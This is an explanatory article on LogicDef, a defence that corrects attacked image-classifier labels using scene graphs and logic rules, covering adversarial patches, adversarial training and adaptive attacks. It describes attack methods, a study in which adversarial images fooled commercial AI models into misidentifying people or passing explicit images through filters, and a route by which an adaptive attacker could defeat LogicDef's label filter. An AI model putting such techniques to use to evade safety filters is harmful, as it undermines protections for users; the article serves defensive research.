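# Interpretable defences against adversarial attacks using scene graphs and logic rules

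## Attacked images, scene graphs and logic rules

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that labels what a picture shows. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the picture so that the classifier mislabels it. One family of defences compares the label with the rest of the scene. These defences list the objects in the image and the relations between them in a scene graph, then apply logic rules, which are if-then statements that a person can read, to work out which label fits. Yang, Kerce and Fekri illustrate the approach in *LOGICDEF* (2022) with a picture of a train that has a door and windows and stands on tracks. An attacker adds a small patch of coloured pixels, and the classifier outputs "cat", although nothing else in the picture suggests a cat.

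### Classifiers and adversarial examples

For an image x, a classifier computes the probability that each label is correct. The probabilities add up to one, and the classifier outputs the label with the highest probability. A high probability does not show that the image is unaltered. In *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), a network labelled a photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97% probability. After the researchers placed a printed sticker on the table, the network output "toaster" with 99% probability.

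The picture with the sticker is an adversarial example, an input altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early instances to 1988 and to spam filters in 2004, and dates the first effective attacks on neural networks to 2013. *Improving deep learning with prior knowledge and cognitive models* (Mumuni and Mumuni, 2024) reproduces a well-known early case, a photograph of a truck that a network labelled "ostrich" after researchers added noise too faint for a person to see. An attack is targeted if the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

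Someone who may repaint the whole picture can always change the label, so a claim of robustness means little without a limit on the attacker. The most common limit is the ℓ∞ limit (read "L-infinity"), which caps the change to each pixel value separately:

‖x′ − x‖∞ = the largest change to any single value ≤ ε

A digital image usually stores each pixel as three colour values between 0 and 255. With ε = 8/255, the attacker may change each of these values by up to 8, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. A value of 100 can therefore end up anywhere from 92 to 108. The altered image looks much the same to a human eye.

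Attackers mostly use projected gradient descent to find a harmful change within the limit. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the classifier's error, and shifts every value slightly in that direction. The attacker then moves any value that has passed the limit back to it. The label has usually changed after dozens or hundreds of steps.

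This needs access to the inner workings of a network, though not necessarily the one under attack, because an image that fools one model often fools others. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) computed their alterations on freely available image models, then tested the altered images on commercial systems, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.2. Their attempts to make a system misidentify a person or let an explicit image past a filter succeeded 22% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These figures are a lower bound, because they deliberately used a basic technique known for about a decade.

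### Adversarial patches

An adversarial patch obeys a different kind of limit. It covers only a small region of the image, but inside that region the attacker may use any colours at all. The toaster sticker was a patch of this sort. Brown and colleagues made it by pasting a trial patch into many photographs at random positions, sizes and angles, and adjusting its pixels to make the target label as probable as possible on average:

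p̂ = the patch p that maximises E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

Here A pastes patch p into image x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E is the average over images, locations and transformations. Because the average covers many scenes, the patch also works in scenes the attacker has never seen. A picture of a real toaster, pasted the same way, fooled the networks far less often. The researchers' explanation is that a classifier has to give one label to a picture of several things, so it learns to respond to the most conspicuous one, and a patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object.

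The attack on the train is narrower. Yang and colleagues' classifier receives each object separately, cropped to the box around it, and the attacker places the patch inside the train's box to stop the classifier from outputting "train".

Patches matter in practice because people can print them. *The Unseen Adversaries* (2026) describes them as typically posters or stickers placed on objects, and its literature review found patch attacks effective against almost every computer vision task. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* by Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025) also lists physical attacks that use printed clothing to interfere with person detectors or projected light to change how a system reads a traffic sign.

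### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training: while the network learns, the developer keeps attacking it and adds the attacked images, with their correct labels, to the lessons. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a contest between two optimisers:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

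The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that makes the network's error L as large as possible for an image x with true label y. The outer part is the training, which searches for network settings θ that keep this worst error small on average.

The method makes models more robust but less accurate on unaltered images. Researchers measure robustness by robust accuracy, the share of attacked images that a model labels correctly. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with the 8/255 limit, Mądry and colleagues reached 45.8% against their strongest attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the most robust model in a public ranking. That model labels 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best undefended model. Bunzel compared 96 of the 98 models ranked for this limit with undefended networks of the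 same or a similar design, and found that the defended models were on average about 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images.

Training against small changes spread over the whole image also does not guarantee protection against a patch, where an attacker can change the pixels by any amount. Brown and colleagues made this objection in 2017, and it partly motivates defences that do not depend on what the attacked pixels look like.

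### Adaptive attacks

How strong a defence looks depends heavily on who attacks it. Suppose a developer adds rules to a classifier, then tests the combination with patches made against the classifier alone. The search for each patch stopped as soon as the classifier output "cat", without checking whether the patch would also get past the rules. The test therefore shows how well the rules repair errors caused by an attacker who did not account for them. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence and targets the whole defended system. In this example, an adaptive attacker would search for a patch that leaves the final label wrong even after the rules are applied.

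The difference can be very large. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of images correctly without any attack. Its accuracy was 86.0% on images made by attacking an undefended copy of the network, and 64.2% on images made by attacking a second network trained with the same defence. The same seven-step attack on the network itself reduced accuracy to 50.0%, and a twenty-step attack reduced it to 45.8%. Anyone who had run only the test with the undefended copy would have concluded that attacks lower accuracy by about one point, but the twenty-step attack lowered it by more than forty.

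*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on hiding or spoiling the gradient that attackers follow. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partially. Four of the seven dropped to 0% accuracy, while adversarial training, also among the nine, kept 47%. A defence can spoil the gradient by including a step that does not respond smoothly to its input. Logic rules are such a step, since a condition is either true or false and a slight change to a pixel usually leaves it unchanged. A gradient attack may therefore fail even when adversarial images exist. Athalye and colleagues attacked defences with such steps by running the defence unchanged in the forward direction and substituting a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

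Later authors knew of this problem and tried to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, mostly without success. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen defences they took from leading conferences, though nearly all had come with an adaptive evaluation. Often the original authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that agents built on the language models of early 2025 could break 13% to 21% of real defences unaided, so the 2020 paper's conclusion that adaptive attacks cannot be automated now looks too strong. Off-the-shelf tests still give misleading results. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes defences that add a spare "dummy" label to the classifier. Standard attacks push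 the image into the dummy label and count that as success, although it does the defender no harm, so the defence scores far better than it should.

The developer of a defence has to show that no attack works, because one working attack is enough to refute it. A good score against patches aimed at the bare classifier is therefore weak evidence for a rule-based defence. The strength of any result on these defences depends partly on which system the attacker was trying to fool.

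### Scene graphs

A scene graph is a structured list of what is in a picture. Its nodes are the objects, each with a label and a box that marks its place, and its edges are relations such as "has" or "on". Each relation forms a triple of subject, relation and object: train, on, tracks. For the train picture, with x₁ to x₄ as names for the four objects, the graph contains:

Train(x₁), Door(x₂), Window(x₃), Tracks(x₄)

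Has(x₁, x₂), Has(x₁, x₃), On(x₁, x₄)

If the patch changes only the classifier's output for the train, Train(x₁) becomes Cat(x₁) and the other six entries stay the same. The graph then describes a cat with a door and a window, on railway tracks.

A scene graph generator is a neural network that produces such a graph from an image. According to *Scene Graph Generation*, a survey by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), most generators work in two steps. An object detector first draws the boxes and labels what is in them. The generator then takes the objects in pairs, looks at the part of the image that covers both, and picks a relation from a fixed list. In terms of probabilities:

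p(graph | image) = p(boxes | image) × p(labels | boxes, image) × p(relations | labels, boxes, image)

The last factor depends on the labels, so in a generator of this design, an error in one label can spread to the relations. For example, the generator may give "on" a lower probability as the relation between a cat and railway tracks than between a train and tracks.

Scene graph generators also make many mistakes on untouched images, and human annotators do not always agree on the right relation. Yang and colleagues cite a recall of 58.1% for Graph R-CNN, the generator used in the LogicDef experiments. This is the share of annotated relations that are among its fifty most confident predictions for an image.

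### Logic rules

A scene graph describes one picture. A logic rule is general, and the rule for the train reads:

Train(X) ← Has(X, Y) ∧ Door(Y) ∧ On(X, Z) ∧ Tracks(Z)

X, Y and Z are variables, which can stand for any object. Words such as Train and Has are predicates. A predicate with one variable gives an object's label, and a predicate with two gives a relation. A predicate together with its variables, such as Has(X, Y), is an atom, which is true or false once particular objects replace the variables. The sign ∧ means "and". The atom to the left of the arrow is the rule's head, or conclusion, and everything to the right is its body, or conditions. The rule means that X is a train if X has a door, Y, and is on tracks, Z.

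To apply the rule, we look for objects that make its body true. In the attacked picture, X can be x₁, Y can be x₂ and Z can be x₄. The graph contains Has(x₁, x₂), Door(x₂), On(x₁, x₄) and Tracks(x₄), so the conclusion Train(x₁) follows. The false entry Cat(x₁) does not affect the derivation, because the body does not include the label of X.

The rule holds in one direction only. If a platform hides the tracks, the rule implies nothing about the object, which may still be a train. The rule contradicts the label "cat" only with the added premise that an object has a single correct label. Logic with such variables and predicates is called first-order logic. Propositional logic treats whole statements as indivisible units, so it would need a separate rule for every object in every picture.

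People can write such rules by hand, or a program can learn them from many scene graphs by inductive logic programming, which derives general rules from examples. Learned rules have exceptions, so Yang and colleagues give each rule a confidence, which is the share of cases in which its conclusion was right. One of their rules is that anything with an engine is an airplane, with a confidence of 0.94. Trains and cars also have engines, so this figure reflects which engines the annotators happened to mark in the pictures.

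### Inferring the label from the surroundings

The attack patch suppresses the classifier's "train" label, but the door, windows and tracks are still in the picture, and together they indicate a train. A rule that uses them can restore the label. LogicDef does this by raising the probability of the labels that its rules support. The rule also explains the label, because a user can read that the object has a door and is on tracks, and check both against the picture. Adversarial training does not provide a comparable explanation.

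This reasoning assumes that the system still recognises the surroundings correctly after the attack. There is some support for this with patches. Brown and colleagues expected that a system which labels objects one by one would label a toaster patch as a toaster without affecting the rest of the image, though they ran no experiment to test this. Yang and colleagues note that a patch can also disrupt the labels of objects whose boxes overlap with the train's, and they restrict their claim to attackers who do not target the scene graph. An adaptive attacker would have good reason to target it, and researchers have shown that scene graph generators are vulnerable to attack. The assumption is weaker for changes bounded by the ℓ∞ limit, since the attacker may also alter every pixel of the door and the tracks.

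The reasoning also depends on the rules being able to distinguish the true label from the false one. They can easily separate a train from a cat, but a bus also has a door and windows and can be ruled out only by the tracks, while a tram has all three. Yang and colleagues give the example of a plane and a bird, both of which have a tail and wings. An engine would distinguish them, but many scene graphs do not record one even when the plane has it. The rules may therefore fail to detect an attack that makes the classifier label a plane "bird" instead of "cat".

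## How rules from a scene graph correct a classifier's label

LogicDef corrects one label at a time. It starts from the probabilities that the attacked classifier gives an object's possible labels. A logic rule "fires", and so supports its label, only when the scene graph satisfies all of the rule's conditions. LogicDef multiplies the probability of every supported label by a large factor, which depends on how accurate the rule was on other pictures. It then outputs the label with the highest result.

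### Where the scene graph comes from

Yang and colleagues assume the system already has a correct box around every object. The classifier, a 101-layer network called ResNet-101, chooses one of 150 labels for each box. These labels go into the scene graph, including any that the attack has made wrong. A patch on the train may also cover the doors and windows that would identify it.

The relations between the objects come from one of two sources. In the easier setting, they come from Visual Genome, a collection of about 100,000 photographs in which people marked objects and relations. LogicDef uses the 50 most common relation types. The annotators worked on clean photographs, so the attack cannot alter these relations, but a deployed system would not have such annotations. In the more realistic setting, the scene graph generator Graph R-CNN predicts the relations from the attacked picture.

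A picture with 12 objects has 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, most of which have no relation worth recording. The generator in *Graph R-CNN for Scene Graph Generation* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2018) therefore discards most pairs early. It scores each pair by how likely objects with those labels are to be related, so a car and a wheel score higher than a wheel and a building. It then predicts relations only for the highest-scoring pairs.

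A patch can interfere with both steps. If the generator also mistakes the train for a cat, it may discard the pair of cat and tracks. Even if it labels the train correctly, it still predicts the relation from a part of the image that includes the patch. On clean images, given the objects' true locations, the generator recovered 54.2% of the annotated relations with its fifty most confident predictions, slightly less than the 58.1% that the LogicDef paper cites. When it also had to label both objects correctly, it recovered 29.6%.

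Human annotations also have gaps. In the standard version of Visual Genome, an average picture has 11.5 objects but only 6.2 relations, and about half of the objects have no relation. LogicDef's rules cannot help with these objects because each rule starts from a relation.

### A rule as a path through the graph

The rules have the following general form:

C(X) ← P₁(X, Y₁) ∧ P₂(Y₁, Y₂) ∧ … ∧ Cₙ(Z)

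C is the label that the rule supports, and the conditions describe a path through the scene graph. The path starts at the object in question, X, and follows one relation after another until it reaches an object Z with a particular label. Yang and colleagues call Z the anchor. The rule that a train is something with a door and on tracks has two branches, so it becomes two separate rules in this form:

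Train(X) ← Has(X, Y) ∧ Door(Y)

Train(X) ← On(X, Z) ∧ Tracks(Z)

Each is weaker than the combined rule. A house also has a door, for example.

A computer can check a path by multiplying matrices. For each relation it builds an adjacency matrix, a table with one row and one column for every object. An entry is 1 if the relation holds between the row's object and the column's object, and 0 otherwise. This is the matrix for "has" in the train picture:

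| Has | x₁ (train) | x₂ (door) | x₃ (window) | x₄ (tracks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ (train) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| x₂ (door) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₃ (window) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x₄ (tracks) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

To test the door rule on x₁, we write the queried object as the vector x = (1, 0, 0, 0) and the anchor as z = (0, 1, 0, 0). Each vector has a 1 in the position of its object. The score of the rule is then:

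score = xᵀ · M_Has · z = 1

Multiplying the matrix by z selects its second column, which shows which objects have the door. Multiplying by xᵀ then selects the first entry of that column, which is 1, so the rule fires. The same calculation for the tracks gives 0. The system again does not use the false label of x₁, but it does rely on the label of x₂ to find the door.

Longer paths need more multiplications. Suppose the picture also contains a platform, x₅, near the tracks. A rule might be that a train is on something near a platform. Its score is xᵀ · M_On · M_Near · z, with the platform as the anchor. The product of the two matrices has a 1 in row 1 and column 5, because one route leads from the train through the tracks to the platform. If the train stood across two tracks, both near the platform, the entry would be 2. When LogicDef applies a rule, it records only whether the rule fires,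 so a train with six doors gets no more support than a train with one.

Some rules follow a relation backwards. For example, one of LogicDef's rules labels an object "building" if a window is "of" it. The relation "of" runs from the window to the building, and swapping the rows and columns of its matrix reverses that direction.

### Learning the rules

Testing one rule is quick, but there are millions of possible rules. With 50 relation types, there are 50³ = 125,000 paths of three relations. Each path can end at any of 150 labels, which gives almost 19 million candidate rules for "train" alone. Conventional inductive logic programming tries candidates one by one and prunes the unpromising ones. Yang and colleagues avoided this approach because it handles labelling errors poorly, and scene graphs contain many of them. They used a differentiable method, which represents the choice between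 relations as numbers that gradient descent can adjust.

The idea goes back to a system called Neural LP by Yang, Yang and Cohen (2017), in *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning*. The survey *Neurosymbolic Methods for Rule Mining* (2024) describes it as one of the first systems to learn both the structure of rules and their weights by gradient descent. Neural LP does not commit to one relation at each step of a path. It uses a weighted mixture of all the relations:

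M_mixed = Σₖ aₖ Mₖ, where the weights aₖ add up to 1

Suppose the weights early in training are 0.7 for "on" and 0.3 for "has". The first row of the mixed matrix is then (0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.7), and the path from the train to the door scores 0.3. Moving weight from "on" to "has" would raise this score, and the gradient measures how quickly. A second set of weights selects the length of the path in the same way.

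LogicDef uses a successor to this system, Neural Logic Inductive Learning (NLIL), from Yang and Song (2019), in *Learn to Explain Efficiently via Neural Logic Inductive Learning*. Neural LP computes its weights separately for each question, so the rule can change from one question to the next. NLIL computes the weights from the label alone, which means that its rule for "train" is the same in every picture. It can also combine several paths into one rule. To do so, it treats the truth of a statement as a number between 0 and 1 and replaces the logical operations with arithmetic:

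p ∧ q = p × q

¬p = 1 − p

The sign ¬ means "not", and "or" can be built from "and" and "not". Three connected networks produce the weights for the relations, the paths and the combinations. During training, NLIL also receives false statements, such as "the tracks are a train", so that a rule that is always true gets a poor score. By the end of training, one option at each point usually has most of the weight. The system keeps that option and drops the rest, leaving an ordinary rule that a person can read.

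Yang and Song also tested whether such rules can identify an object without using its appearance. Given only the annotated scene graph, the rules ranked the correct label first, out of 150 labels, for 51% of objects. A neural network that used the object's appearance scored 53%, and a simple method that chose the most frequent label for each relation scored 40%. When the correct label only had to be among the top five, the network scored 81% and the rules 52%, which suggests that the rules usually either find the right label or provide little useful information. The experiment supports LogicDef's premise that the surroundings often identify an object, but the surroundings in this test were correctly labelled and not under attack.

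Many of the learned rules match common sense, such as one that describes a car as something that has a wheel and a window. Others are poor. Yang and Song list one that applies the label "bush" to anything that is not a tree, and another that applies "backpack" to anything a person is with. The bush rule would be dangerous in a defence, because if a patch changed a tree's label to "cat", the rule would label the tree "bush". LogicDef's path form excludes this rule because it does not allow negation.

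The confidence of a rule, written λ below, is its precision, the fraction of cases in which the rule fires and is correct, out of all the cases in which it fires. Trains that the rule misses do not affect it. Precision depends on which objects are common in the collection. A rule that identifies trains by their doors would have low precision among photographs of houses and much higher precision among photographs of railway stations.

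### Rules taken from ConceptNet

LogicDef can also use rules that nobody learned from pictures. Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe a public network of more than 21 million links between words and phrases. The links come from volunteers, online games, dictionaries and databases built by experts, and a typical one records that a dog has a tail. Yang and colleagues collected the "has a" links between their 150 labels and turned each link into a pair of rules. The link from "cat" to "tail" gives:

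Cat(X) ← HasA(X, Y) ∧ Tail(Y)

Tail(Y) ← PartOf(Y, X) ∧ Cat(X)

They obtained 297 rules, or about two for each label. They call the version of LogicDef that uses only these rules "zero-shot" because it learns no rules from scene graphs, though the classifier still needs training images. The paper does not specify what confidence it gives to rules from ConceptNet, and measuring their precision would require annotated pictures.

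The conversion reverses the meaning of the link. ConceptNet records that cats have tails, but under the first rule, anything with a tail is a cat. Dogs, horses and planes also have tails, and if ConceptNet links each of them to "tail", a single tail in the picture triggers a rule for each of these labels. The second rule has a similar flaw, since cats also have paws.

A "has a" link may not describe a part. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (Shen and Kejriwal, 2020) reproduces ConceptNet's definition of "has a". The relation covers possessions as well as parts, and is only "often the reverse of PartOf". A link recording that people have cars would produce the rule that a car is part of a person.

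The second type of rule can also spread the attacker's error. Suppose the patch changes the train's label to "cat", and the graph records the door as part of this object. The rule then supports changing the door's label to "tail". Despite these flaws, the ConceptNet rules recovered much of the lost accuracy in the LogicDef experiments, so they must be right reasonably often for the objects that annotators tend to mark.

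ConceptNet also records that a cat is an animal and a train is a vehicle. Yang and colleagues used these links to arrange their labels in a tree, with "object" at the top, and trained the rule learner from the top down. The model for a broad label such as "animal" learns from its own examples and a random 10% of its subclasses' examples. The model for "cat" starts with the animal model's settings and continues training on cats. Subclasses inherit rules in this sense, which improved accuracy when each label had only 50 to 500 examples. However, an inherited rule does not separate subclasses of the same class, because a feature that all animals share supports "dog" as much as "cat".

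### Weighing the rules against the classifier

Suppose the tracks rule supports "train", but the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99%. LogicDef resolves such conflicts with posterior regularization, which changes a model's probabilities as little as possible while making them fit a set of constraints. Hu, Ma and colleagues had earlier used this technique to add logic rules to networks that analyse text (*Harnessing Deep Neural Networks with Logic Rules*, 2016).

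Let f(c) be the classifier's probability for label c and m(c) the defended model's probability. Let rⱼ(c) be 1 if rule j fires and supports label c, and 0 otherwise. The method looks for the probabilities m that minimise the sum of two quantities:

Σ_c m(c) log[ m(c) / f(c) ] + π Σⱼ λⱼ [ 1 − Σ_c m(c) rⱼ(c) ]

The first quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when m equals f. The second is a penalty for probability that m places on labels other than the one a firing rule supports, and it is larger for rules with higher confidence λ. The weight π sets how much rule violations matter relative to closeness to the classifier. Rules that do not fire add a constant to the penalty, so they do not affect the answer.

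To find the minimum, we take the derivative with respect to m(c) and set it to zero. The probabilities must also add up to 1, which the method of Lagrange multipliers enforces by adding an unknown constant α:

log m(c) − log f(c) + 1 − π Σⱼ λⱼ rⱼ(c) + α = 0

Solving for m(c) gives:

m(c) = f(c) · exp( π Σⱼ λⱼ rⱼ(c) ) · e^−(1 + α)

The last factor is the same for every label, and its only role is to make the probabilities add up to 1. We can therefore leave it out and write:

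m(c) ∝ f(c) · exp( π Σⱼ λⱼ rⱼ(c) )

This is LogicDef's correction formula. No other solution is as good, because the first quantity is convex and the second is linear. The system adds up the confidences of all firing rules for a label, multiplies the sum by π, and multiplies the label's probability by e raised to the result. It then rescales all the probabilities to add up to 1. Hu and colleagues derive the same result with a different constant, which cancels in the rescaling. *LogicMP* (2023), which describes a neural network layer for logic rules, gives a formula of the same form for its own constraints.

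The formula needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its internal settings, so LogicDef can apply it to a trained network. However, f(c) comes from the attacked image, so the first quantity keeps the defended model close to the probabilities that the attacker has manipulated. The rules have to be strong enough to outweigh this effect.

### How strongly a rule counts

Yang and colleagues chose π = 20 after trying different values on a separate set of images. With this value, a rule with a confidence of 0.9 multiplies the probability of its label by e¹⁸, or about 66 million. If the attacked classifier gives "cat" a probability of 99% and "train" 0.01%, and only this one rule for "train" fires, the defended model gives "train" a probability of more than 99.9%. "Cat" would remain the more likely label only if the classifier gave it more than about 66 million times the probability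 of "train".

This result follows from the two quantities in the objective, the divergence from the classifier and the penalty for violating the rule. Moving all the probability to "train" gives a divergence of log(1/0.0001), or about 9.2. Leaving it all on "cat" gives almost no divergence but a penalty of 20 × 0.9 = 18, so "train" has the lower total.

Even a rule that is wrong half of the time, with a confidence of 0.5, multiplies the probability of its label by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. A rule that is right nine times out of ten would, on its own, justify odds of nine to one, but LogicDef gives it odds of 66 million to one. LogicDef's confidence values therefore do not work as ordinary probabilities. Hu and colleagues used a value of 6 where LogicDef uses 20, so an ordinary rule of theirs could change the odds by a factor of about 400 at most. A high value makes sense after a successful attack,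 when the classifier's output is nearly worthless, but it is riskier on a clean image, where the classifier may well be right.

Yang and colleagues say that LogicDef alerts the user when the classifier violates the rules. However, the correction formula applies to every object, whether or not an attack has taken place, so a wrong rule that fires on a clean image can replace a correct label with a false one.

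The following example uses invented numbers for the train picture. Suppose that a door supports "bus" with a confidence of 0.5 and "train" with a confidence of 0.3, while tracks support "train" with a confidence of 0.9:

| Label | Attacked classifier | Sum of confidences | Multiplier | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.970 | 0 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Bus | 0.002 | 0.5 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,000 | 44 |
| Train | 0.001 | 0.3 + 0.9 = 1.2 | e²⁴ ≈ 26 billion | 26 million |

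All other labels together have a probability of 0.027, and no rules fire for them. The defended model outputs "train" with near certainty. If a platform hides the tracks, the sum for "train" drops to 0.3 and its product to 0.4, while the product for "bus" remains 44. The defended model now outputs "bus" with a probability of about 97%. This differs from the attacker's label but is also wrong, and its probability is almost as high as the one the attacked classifier gave to "cat".

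When rules for two labels have similar total confidence, the classifier's probabilities decide between them. Suppose the train has a visible engine, which triggers a rule for "airplane" with confidence 0.94, and the only other rule triggered supports "train" with confidence 0.9. The rules then favour "airplane" by a factor of e⁰·⁸, or about 2.2. The classifier's probabilities can still outweigh this difference and make "train" the final label, but they come from the attacked image.

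The sum in the exponent also favours labels with many rules. Two firing rules with a confidence of 0.9 have a total of 1.8, while ten with a confidence of 0.2 have a total of 2. If the classifier considers the two labels equally likely, the label with ten rules gets a score about 55 times as high. The formula treats every rule as a separate piece of evidence, even if several rules describe the same thing. Suppose the learner finds one rule that a train is on tracks, and a second that a train is on tracks near a platform. In a picture of a station, both fire because of the same tracks. If each has a confidence of 0.9, the multiplier rises from 66 million to its square, about 4 million billion. A label can collect more rules than others if annotators describe its parts in detail or if it has more links in ConceptNet.

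The correction formula does not count missing evidence against a label. Yang and colleagues introduce LogicDef by observing that a person would doubt the label "cat" because the picture shows no paws. In the formula, missing paws only prevent a rule for "cat" from firing, and the probability of "cat" falls only if a rule for another label fires. If no rules fire, every multiplier is 1 and the attacker's label stays in place.

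### Removing unlikely labels first

A sparse scene graph often supports several labels equally well, such as plane and bird when the graph leaves out the plane's engine. Yang and colleagues therefore remove most labels before applying the rules. They reason that objects with similar parts in a scene graph usually look different.

The filter uses the classifier's features, the numbers that its last convolutional layer computes from the image. For each label C, the developers calculate the average features of the training images, u_C, and a covariance matrix S_C, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. For a new object with features h, the system then computes the Mahalanobis distance to each label:

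d_C = √[ (h − u_C)ᵀ S_C⁻¹ (h − u_C) ]

This distance takes the usual spread of each feature into account. Suppose planes have two independent features, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. An object that differs from the average plane by 2 in only the first feature is at a distance of 2. An object that differs by 4 in only the second is at a distance of 1, because planes often vary that much in that feature. LogicDef keeps the K = 15 labels with the smallest distances, a tenth of the total, and applies the correction formula only to them. If "plane" is among the 15 and "bird" is not, the wings and tail support only "plane".

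This works only if the true label remains among the nearest 15 after the attack. Yang and colleagues argue that it will, because attackers can change an image only to a limited extent, so its features should stay close to the original's. This does not follow, because small changes to an image can cause large changes inside a network, which is why adversarial examples exist. The argument also relies on limits such as the ℓ∞ limit, which patches do not obey.

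The filter is also closely tied to the classifier that the attacker has fooled. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, examined Mahalanobis distances in the features of trained networks. They used one covariance matrix, Σ, for all labels. In that case, the squared distance expands to:

hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h − 2 u_Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + u_Cᵀ Σ⁻¹ u_C

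The first term is the same for every label, so it does not affect which label is nearest. The rest is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is also how the final layer of an ordinary classifier computes its scores. When Lee and colleagues labelled images by the nearest average, they got about the same accuracy as with the network's own output.

LogicDef uses a separate covariance matrix for each label, so its distances do not reduce exactly to this form. Separate matrices are also harder to estimate. *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) explains that methods of this kind share one matrix to avoid numerical problems when labels have too few examples. A standard ResNet-101 produces 2,048 features after averaging over the image, so each matrix would contain about 2.1 million different values. The filter and the classifier still depend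 on the same features, so a patch that moves those features far enough towards "cat" to change the classifier's output may also push "train" down the filter's ranking.

If "train" falls to sixteenth place, its probability becomes zero. Multiplying it by 66 million still gives zero, so no rule can restore the label, however clear the door and the tracks are. An adaptive attacker can therefore defeat LogicDef with a patch that brings 15 other labels closer than the true one, without changing the scene graph or finding a false label that satisfies the rules. Because the distances change smoothly with the features, the attacker can follow their gradient directly and avoid the true-or-false steps in the rules.

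A larger K makes it harder for an attack to push the true label off the list, but it also leaves more false labels for the rules to support by mistake. With K = 1, the rules could never change the outcome, and with K = 150 there would be no filter. Yang and colleagues found that values between 10 and 15 worked best, but they tested these values with patches aimed at the classifier alone.

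## How well the rules restored accuracy under patch attacks

Yang and colleagues tested LogicDef in a single published experiment in 2022. Under attack, the best version, which used relations annotated by people, reached 97% of the undefended classifier's accuracy on clean images. With relations from a scene graph generator, LogicDef reached about 88%.

### The experiment

The researchers used 56,000 Visual Genome images for training and 26,000 for testing, with 150 object labels and 50 types of relation. They fine-tuned only the final layer of a pretrained ResNet-101 network and resized each object's crop to 224 × 224 pixels.

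It labelled 36.1% of the objects in clean images correctly. Guessing at random among 150 labels would give 0.7%. Yang and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the number of labels and to errors in Visual Genome's boxes and labels.

They then made a separate square patch for each object in the test set, using 50 optimisation steps. The attack was untargeted:

δ̂ = the patch δ that minimises E[ 1( f(A(δ, Iₓ, l)) = C ) ]

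Here Iₓ is the part of the image that contains object x, A pastes the patch into it at location l, and C is the true label. The function 1(·) equals 1 if the classifier f still outputs C and 0 otherwise, so its average is the share of locations at which the attack fails.

Each of these patches had to work in only one known picture, whereas Brown and colleagues designed theirs to work in any scene. Such a patch is easier to make, but the attacker needs the picture in advance. Yang and colleagues also added their patches digitally, after the photograph was taken.

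The patch could take up at most 20% of the "size" of the object's region, but the main text does not make clear whether size means area or side length. The largest patch would be about 100 × 100 pixels if it means area, or about 45 × 45 pixels, covering 4% of the region, if it means side length. The attack would be much stronger with the larger patch.

### Overall accuracy

LogicDef ran with three sets of rules: those from ConceptNet, those learned from scene graphs, and both together. The comparison method was adversarial training.

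| System | Relations | Accuracy | Share of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended classifier, no attack | none | 0.361 | 100% |
| Adversarial training, attacked | none | 0.152 | 42% |
| ConceptNet rules, attacked | generated | 0.295 | 82% |
| Learned rules, attacked | generated | 0.314 | 87% |
| Both sets of rules, attacked | generated | 0.316 | 88% |
| ConceptNet rules, attacked | annotated | 0.313 | 87% |
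| Learned rules, attacked | annotated | 0.336 | 93% |
| Both sets of rules, attacked | annotated | 0.349 | 97% |

Every version of LogicDef did about twice as well as adversarial training, but adversarial training may have been a weak baseline. The main text does not specify whether adversarial training adjusted the whole network or, like the ordinary training, only the final layer. If the earlier layers stayed fixed, the network had little room to learn features that resist a patch.

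The 97% comes from the last row (0.349 / 0.361). Yang and colleagues report this figure in their introduction and results, but 94% in their conclusion. The 94% matches neither result for the combined rules, and the closest value in the table is the 93% for learned rules with annotated relations. The 86% they report for ConceptNet rules alone also requires annotated relations.

A deployed system would have no annotators to help it, so the fairer comparison is 0.316 for the rules against 0.152 for adversarial training, and the rules still have a large advantage.

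Even the setting with generated relations is easier than deployment, because the system receives the correct box around every object. Yang, Lu and colleagues found that, on clean images, Graph R-CNN fully recovered 29.6% of annotated triples when given the correct boxes, but only 11.4% when it had to find the boxes itself.

Yang and colleagues conclude that LogicDef is insensitive to errors in the relations, since each version kept at least 90% of its accuracy when generated relations replaced annotated ones. This is true of overall accuracy but not of every label. With the combined rules, accuracy fell from 0.606 to 0.408 for "man" and from 0.465 to 0.341 for "bed", slightly below the 0.362 that adversarial training achieved for "bed".

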